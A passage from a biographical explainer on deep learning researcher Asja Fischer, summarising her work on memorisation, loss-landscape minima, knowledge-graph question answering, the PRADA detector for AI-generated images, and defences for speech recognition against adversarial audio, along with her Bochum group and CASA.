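A simple learning rule could use these movements to update the weights. It resembles spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the observed tendency of synapses to strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fires first. But the theory still assumes connections of equal strength in both directions, and the early signal shrinks with every layer it crosses. Bengio and Fischer called the work "only a stepping stone". *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (2022) extended the link between inference and backpropagation to a broader family of models.

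### Do neural networks just memorise?

By the time Fischer was in Bonn, other researchers had shown that deep networks can learn completely random labels. If someone labels each photograph "cat" or "lorry" by tossing a coin, a large network can learn to reproduce every label. There is no rule to find, so the network must have memorised them. Networks might also memorise real data, which would make their success on new examples hard to explain.

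In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and replaced some or all of the labels with random ones, or the images with random pixels. Fischer is eighth of the eleven authors, and the first four contributed equally, so she probably had a supporting role.

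Their main finding was that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise later. When some of the labels were random, accuracy on new, correctly labelled examples peaked before the network had fitted its training data, then fell as the network learned the wrong labels. This is a good reason to stop training early if some labels may be wrong.

Several other tests supported the same conclusion. The researchers trained a network 100 times, each from a different random start and for a single pass through the data. With real data, it consistently got some examples right and others wrong, which suggests that only some fit a common pattern. With random images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, made noise much harder to memorise, with little loss of accuracy on real data.

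The authors acknowledged that the study doesn't explain why networks find patterns that carry over to new data. They also didn't use data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies of each image. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) considers this a gap in this line of research. The basic finding has lasted, however, and *Memorization in image classification* (2026) still cites it. That paper adds that networks which have memorised the same random labels can classify new images very differently.

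### Flat and sharp minima

Another way to study training is to look at where it ends. One can picture the loss as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Training goes downhill until it reaches a low point, or minimum. In a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, while in a sharp one they raise it steeply. Many researchers suspected that networks whose training ends in a flat minimum do better on new data.

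*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) examines what determines whether training ends in a flat or a sharp minimum. Fischer, still in Bonn, was the fifth of seven authors. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual method of training on small batches of data. Smaller batches give noisier estimates of the slopes, and a higher learning rate amplifies the noise. The researchers derived that the ratio of learning rate to batch size controls how strongly training favours flat minima over deep ones. If two minima are equally deep but one curves four times as sharply in one direction, training is twice as likely to end in the flatter one.

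The derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which the authors called unrealistic. Their experiments still agreed with several of its predictions, except when the learning rate was too high or the batches too small. Luo and Wang (2020) later found in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* that the relationship may not hold beyond this special case.

The follow-up appeared in July 2018, after Fischer had moved to Bochum, and a later version went to ICLR 2019. In *DNN's Sharpest Directions Along the SGD Trajectory*, Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018) tracked the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. This curvature grows early in training, up to a peak that is lower for higher learning rates and smaller batches. By then the steps are so long that they tend to overshoot the minimum along these directions. In a small image network, doubling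 the step along the sharpest direction raised the loss by 2.1% on average, while halving it lowered the loss by about 2%.

The researchers then cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its normal value along only the sharpest directions. On CIFAR-10, a larger network trained this way reached a minimum almost four times as sharp as with ordinary training, but its accuracy was slightly higher, at about 87% versus about 86.5%. These are averages of two runs, so the improvement may be chance, but the extra sharpness clearly did little harm. Flatness therefore can't fully explain good performance. It may still be a useful sign, since ordinary training with a learning rate ten times higher gave both a much flatter minimum and the best accuracy, 88%.

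### Answering questions from a knowledge graph

Fischer's work with Denis Lukovnikov and Jens Lehmann in Bonn was more practical. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as the link between *Dracula* and its author, Bram Stoker. A "simple question", such as "Who wrote *Dracula*?", needs just one of these facts. The right fact is hard to find because there are millions of them and people can phrase the same question in many ways.

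Earlier systems usually split the job between separate components, such as one to spot the name and another to identify the relation. In *Neural Network-based Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs on Word and Character Level*, Lukovnikov, Fischer and colleagues (2017) trained one neural network for the whole job. The network ranks pairs of a subject and a relation, here *Dracula* and "author", and the best pair leads to the answer. It processes the question both as words and as individual characters. Words carry more meaning, but the spelling helps with the many rare names that may not appear in the training data.

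Paper Digest's *Most Influential WWW 2017 Paper* (2026) ranks the paper tenth among those from the 2017 World Wide Web conference. The three researchers later returned to the same task with BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text before it is given any of the questions. By the time that work appeared as *Pretrained Transformers for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020), Fischer was in Bochum, where Lukovnikov later took a post too.

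## What do she and her group do in Bochum, and what has she said about the risks of AI?

Fischer's group in Bochum studies the theory of deep learning and the security problems that machine learning creates or might help to solve. Its recent security work includes recognising AI-generated images and defending speech recognition against manipulated audio. Fischer has publicly warned that generated images can spread disinformation and replace the work of professional artists.

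### Foundations and security

According to Ruhr University Bochum, the chair's main goal is to advance the foundations of deep learning. Deep networks work very well, but nobody fully understands why, and the group thinks people need to understand this before they can rely on the networks.

Some of this research continues Fischer's earlier work on the loss landscape. Suppose engineers train the same network twice, from different random starts, and average the two sets of weights. The average often performs much worse than either network, which means the loss rises between the two sets of weights. If there is no such rise, the two networks are "linearly mode connected". *Layer-wise linear mode connectivity* (2024), which Fischer wrote with Linara Adilova and three others, studies this property one layer at a time.

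The group's security research covers adversarial examples, defences against fake media and uncertainty quantification, which means estimating how far to trust a model's answer. These topics overlap because unusual uncertainty can be a sign that someone has tampered with the input.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), which Ruhr University Bochum lists among the group's publications, doesn't fit neatly under either heading. It is about whether a language model can correctly describe a change to its input that would have changed its answer.

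### CASA

Much of the security work takes place within CASA, Bochum's Cluster of Excellence for cyber security. The German Research Foundation (DFG) began funding it on 1 January 2019 (Kremer, 2025) and provided 30 million euros for the first phase (HGI, *5 Years of Excellence*). CASA then stood for "Cyber Security in the Age of Large-Scale Adversaries", meaning organised criminal networks and attackers acting in a state's interests, who have the money and skill to do lasting damage. CASA considered existing security technology inadequate against them.

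The second phase runs from 2026 to 2032 under the name "Securing the Digital Society". Ruhr University Bochum's *Ceremonial launch of the new funding phase* reports funding of about 53 million euros, over three quarters more than the first phase had for the same number of years. The aims have also broadened. DFG's *EXC 2092* lists AI-based misinformation and voter polarisation among the research topics, alongside ransomware and quantum technology.

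CASA now has six research hubs, which cover algorithms, hardware, software, users and society. The sixth is the closest to Fischer's work on fake images. CASA's *Research Hub 6* describes its subject as security and trust in emerging technologies, including the misuse of generative AI.

Fischer is one of about 40 principal investigators, the senior researchers who share responsibility for the cluster. CASA chose mostly security specialists, along with leading researchers from neighbouring fields. Fischer seems to be in the second group, because CASA lists her focus as deep learning models and methods and doesn't mention security.

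Her current hub is less clear, because CASA's list of investigators doesn't give their hubs. In the first phase, CASA filed at least one of her papers under Hub C, "Secure Systems". That paper, *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech* (Fischer, Pizarro and Pizzi, 2024), tested whether training speech recognisers on noisy recordings also protects them from attack. She may now be in Hub 6, but this is a guess based on the hub's topic.

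### The Lamarr fellowship and the energy project

Fischer's Lamarr fellowship, which became public in March 2024, is worth up to 600,000 euros over four years. Milica Gašić of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf became a fellow in the same round, the programme's third. According to the Horst Görtz Institute, Fischer aims to improve the detection of generated images and to find ways to protect data from illegal use by generative models.

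Fischer is also a principal investigator in "Spatio-temporal Statistics for the Transition of Energy and Transport", a DFG Transregio, which is a collaborative research centre that several universities run together. Spatio-temporal statistics deals with data that vary by place and time, such as electricity demand and road traffic.

### PRADA: tracing an image to its generator

The group's work on fake images began with *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), which Fischer wrote with Joel Frank and four others. More recently, *PRADA* (Damm, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for recognising images made by autoregressive generators and identifying which model made them. Fischer is the last of the paper's four authors, and it went to the Findings track of CVPR 2026, a major computer vision conference.

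Like a chatbot, an autoregressive image generator builds its output from tokens and calculates how probable each possible next token is, given the earlier ones. Its tokens stand for pieces of an image, whereas a chatbot's are words or parts of words. Older types of image generator don't provide such probabilities directly.

The generator can calculate each probability with or without the user's prompt. PRADA starts from the ratio of the two, or more precisely its logarithm:

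Δ = ln p(token | prompt, earlier tokens) − ln p(token | earlier tokens)

Suppose a token has probability 0.08 with the prompt "a lighthouse" and 0.02 without it. The prompt makes the token four times as likely, so Δ is ln 4, or about 1.39. A generator favors tokens that fit the prompt, so this ratio should tend to be higher in its own images than in real photographs.

Other researchers had already used the ratio for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular image was in a model's training data. They had tuned their scoring formula to one family of generators, called VAR. When Damm and colleagues applied it to images from a different generator, Infinity-2B, it did no better than guessing. They therefore fitted a separate score to each generator. To test an image against one generator, PRADA does the following:

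1. It gets a prompt for the image from BLIP-2, a model that writes captions. Some generators take a category such as "lighthouse" instead of a prompt, and for these it uses the category.
2. It converts the image into the generator's tokens.
3. It runs the generator as if it were producing this image, and records each token's probability with and without the prompt.
4. It combines the two probabilities as (2 − α) · ln p(with prompt) − α · ln p(without prompt). If α is 1, this is the plain ratio, but PRADA learns the best value for each generator.
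5. It converts each result into a score with a tiny neural network, which has only 321 adjustable numbers.
6. It averages the scores. Some generators build an image from coarse to fine, so PRADA averages each level of detail separately and learns how much each level should count.

PRADA repeats this for every candidate generator and picks the one with the highest score. If no score is above zero, it classifies the image as either real or the work of an unknown generator.

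Damm and colleagues tested PRADA on 84,000 images from twelve generators. Eight generators that take a category produced 10,000 images each, and four that take a text prompt produced 1,000 each. The researchers set aside 250 real and 250 generated images per generator to fit the score. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random generated image scores higher than a random real one, which is 50% for guessing.

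| Method | Category generators | Text-prompt generators |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 93.7% | 99.4% |
| B-Free | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| RINE | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Corvi | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| D³QE | 96.6% | 76.5% |
| Plain probability ratio | 77.1% | 70.4% |

Four existing detectors beat PRADA on category generators, and one, B-Free, beat it on text-prompt generators. But PRADA needs very little data. With only 25 real and 25 generated images per generator, it reached 97.7% on the text-prompt group, whereas B-Free's developers trained it on more than 300,000 images. Without the learned α or the weights for levels of detail, PRADA reached 87.1% on text-prompt generators, and adding α alone raised this to 98.3%.

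PRADA can also identify which generator made an image, which an ordinary real-or-fake detector can't do. It was right for 88.0% of images in the category group and 96.3% in the text-prompt group, compared with about 11% and 20% for random guessing. It rarely confused the two very similar versions of LlamaGen. It did worse with three of the coarse-to-fine generators, whose images it sometimes mistook for each other's or for real ones.

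Images on social media have often been compressed or cropped, so the researchers also tested detection on altered images. Detection mostly stayed very good in the text-prompt group. In the category group, it held up fairly well when they compressed or blurred the images, but dropped quickly when they cropped them or added noise.

PRADA's main limitation is that it needs access to the generator's probabilities. A company could use it to check for images from its own model, but outsiders couldn't if the company keeps those probabilities private. Someone spreading disinformation could also choose a generator that isn't on the list of candidates. Each check takes as much computation as generating an image, and a longer list makes a false alarm more likely.

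A bad caption can also hurt the result. When the researchers used the original prompts instead of BLIP-2's captions, the average AUROC for text-prompt generators rose to 99.99%. An investigator would rarely have the original prompt, but the increase suggests that better captions would help.

### Protecting speech recognition

An adversarial example for speech recognition is a recording with added noise, ideally too faint to notice. A person hears the original sentence, while the software transcribes one the attacker chose. This could be dangerous if the software controls a car or the locks of a house.

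In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that requires little computation. Fischer is again the last of four authors. For each recording, the defence randomly picks one of three formats for storing the numbers in the speech recogniser's neural network, some more precise than others. The recogniser usually produces almost the same transcript in all three, but an attacker tunes the noise to one format, and small rounding differences in another can make the attack fail.

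The researchers trained twelve English speech recognisers, covering four designs and the three formats. They attacked each with 100 recordings manipulated by a standard attack and another 100 manipulated by one that hides the noise where people are least likely to hear it. When the recogniser used the format the attacker expected, almost every attack produced exactly the chosen sentence. With random formats, 28% to 66% of the standard attacks failed to do so, depending on the recogniser, as did 12% to 66% of the better-hidden attacks. Tests with six German recognisers gave similar results.

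The attacks' failure rate can't go much above two thirds, because the defence randomly picks the format the attacker prepared for one time in three. An attack also counts as failed if even one word is wrong. In one recogniser, 39% of the standard attacks failed, but the transcripts differed from the attacker's sentences in only about 11% of the words. This suggests that the defence often damages the attacker's message without removing it.

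Most of the recognisers stayed about as accurate on normal speech. The biggest exception was one whose word error rate on clear recordings rose from 2.9% to 3.8%.

Comparing the transcripts from all three formats can also reveal an attack, since a manipulated recording tends to produce transcripts that differ. This gave an AUROC between 75% and 98%. DistriBlock, an earlier detector that Fischer developed with Matías Pizarro and Dorothea Kolossa, did better on most recognisers, with 94% to 99%. But it needs the recogniser's internal probabilities, while the new method needs only the transcripts.

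Neither method stops an attacker who knows about it. When the researchers tuned the noise to all three formats at once, every attack succeeded, and comparing transcripts detected the attacks no better than guessing. Combining the two detectors forced the attacker to add more noise. In one German test, the speech had about 60 times as much energy as the noise when the attacker had to evade only the new method, but slightly less energy than the noise when the attacker had to evade the strictest combination. The combined detector still missed these attacks, so the extra noise helps only if someone is near the voice assistant to hear it.

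### Members of the group

Denis Lukovnikov, who worked with Fischer in Bonn on answering questions from knowledge graphs, is now a postdoc in her group. His recent research is on watermarks, hidden signals that an image generator builds into its output so that software can later recognise it. He and the doctoral student Andreas Müller presented ClusterMark, a watermark for autoregressive generators, at CVPR 2026.

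Müller has been a doctoral student since 2023, funded by CASA, and names Fischer as his current supervisor. He studied IT security in Braunschweig and worked at Volkswagen as an internal auditor and data analyst. He has also attacked watermarks, in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025), which is about faking the watermarks of another common type of image generator. Ruhr University Bochum credits Erwin Quiring and Fischer with supervising that work.

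Simon Damm, one of PRADA's two lead authors, is also a doctoral student at the chair. His work includes AnomalyDINO, a method for spotting anomalies in images from only a few examples. Henning Petzka, another PRADA author, joined as a postdoc in September 2025. He earned a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Toronto before moving into machine learning.

Linara Adilova, a former doctoral student, defended her thesis, *Generalization in Deep Learning: From Theory to Practice*, on 21 February 2025. Generalisation is a network's ability to do well on examples it wasn't trained on.

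Sina Däubener, a mathematician who had worked as a data scientist, was a doctoral student at the chair within CASA. According to CASA's *Women in IT Security*, she studied how networks with built-in randomness can detect and prevent adversarial attacks. The university library published her *Leveraging stochasticity to increase the robustness of artificial neural networks* in 2024. This is probably her dissertation, although Ruhr University Bochum doesn't list it as one.

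### What Fischer has said about AI

When Fischer received the Lamarr fellowship, the Horst Görtz Institute quoted her as saying that researchers must explore what generative models could be used for, but also "monitor the risks they pose to society". For example, she said that photorealistic generated images can spread disinformation and threaten highly skilled artistic professions by replacing artists' work. She also asked how to keep image data from being used by generative models.

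These problems need different solutions. A detector such as PRADA can help expose a fake news photograph, but it won't help an illustrator whose client knowingly chooses a cheaper generated picture. Protecting images from use in training might help artists more, though a model trained on other people's pictures could still compete with them. Fischer was talking about image generators, so her statement isn't evidence of her views on AI regulation or the risks of more advanced AI.

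In the PRADA paper, Damm and colleagues, including Fischer, write that scams and disinformation made with generative AI could erode trust in digital media, society and democratic processes. The paper acknowledges funding from both CASA and the Lamarr fellowship programme.

Fischer also talked about AI and security in episode 53 of *Exzellent erklärt*, a German podcast about the country's Clusters of Excellence. Her fellow guest was Christof Paar, a founding director of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum. Paar covered hardware trojans (malicious changes hidden in a device's circuits) and attacks that use AI. According to CASA's *Podcasts on Cyber Security*, Fischer discussed how AI can improve IT security as well as help attackers.
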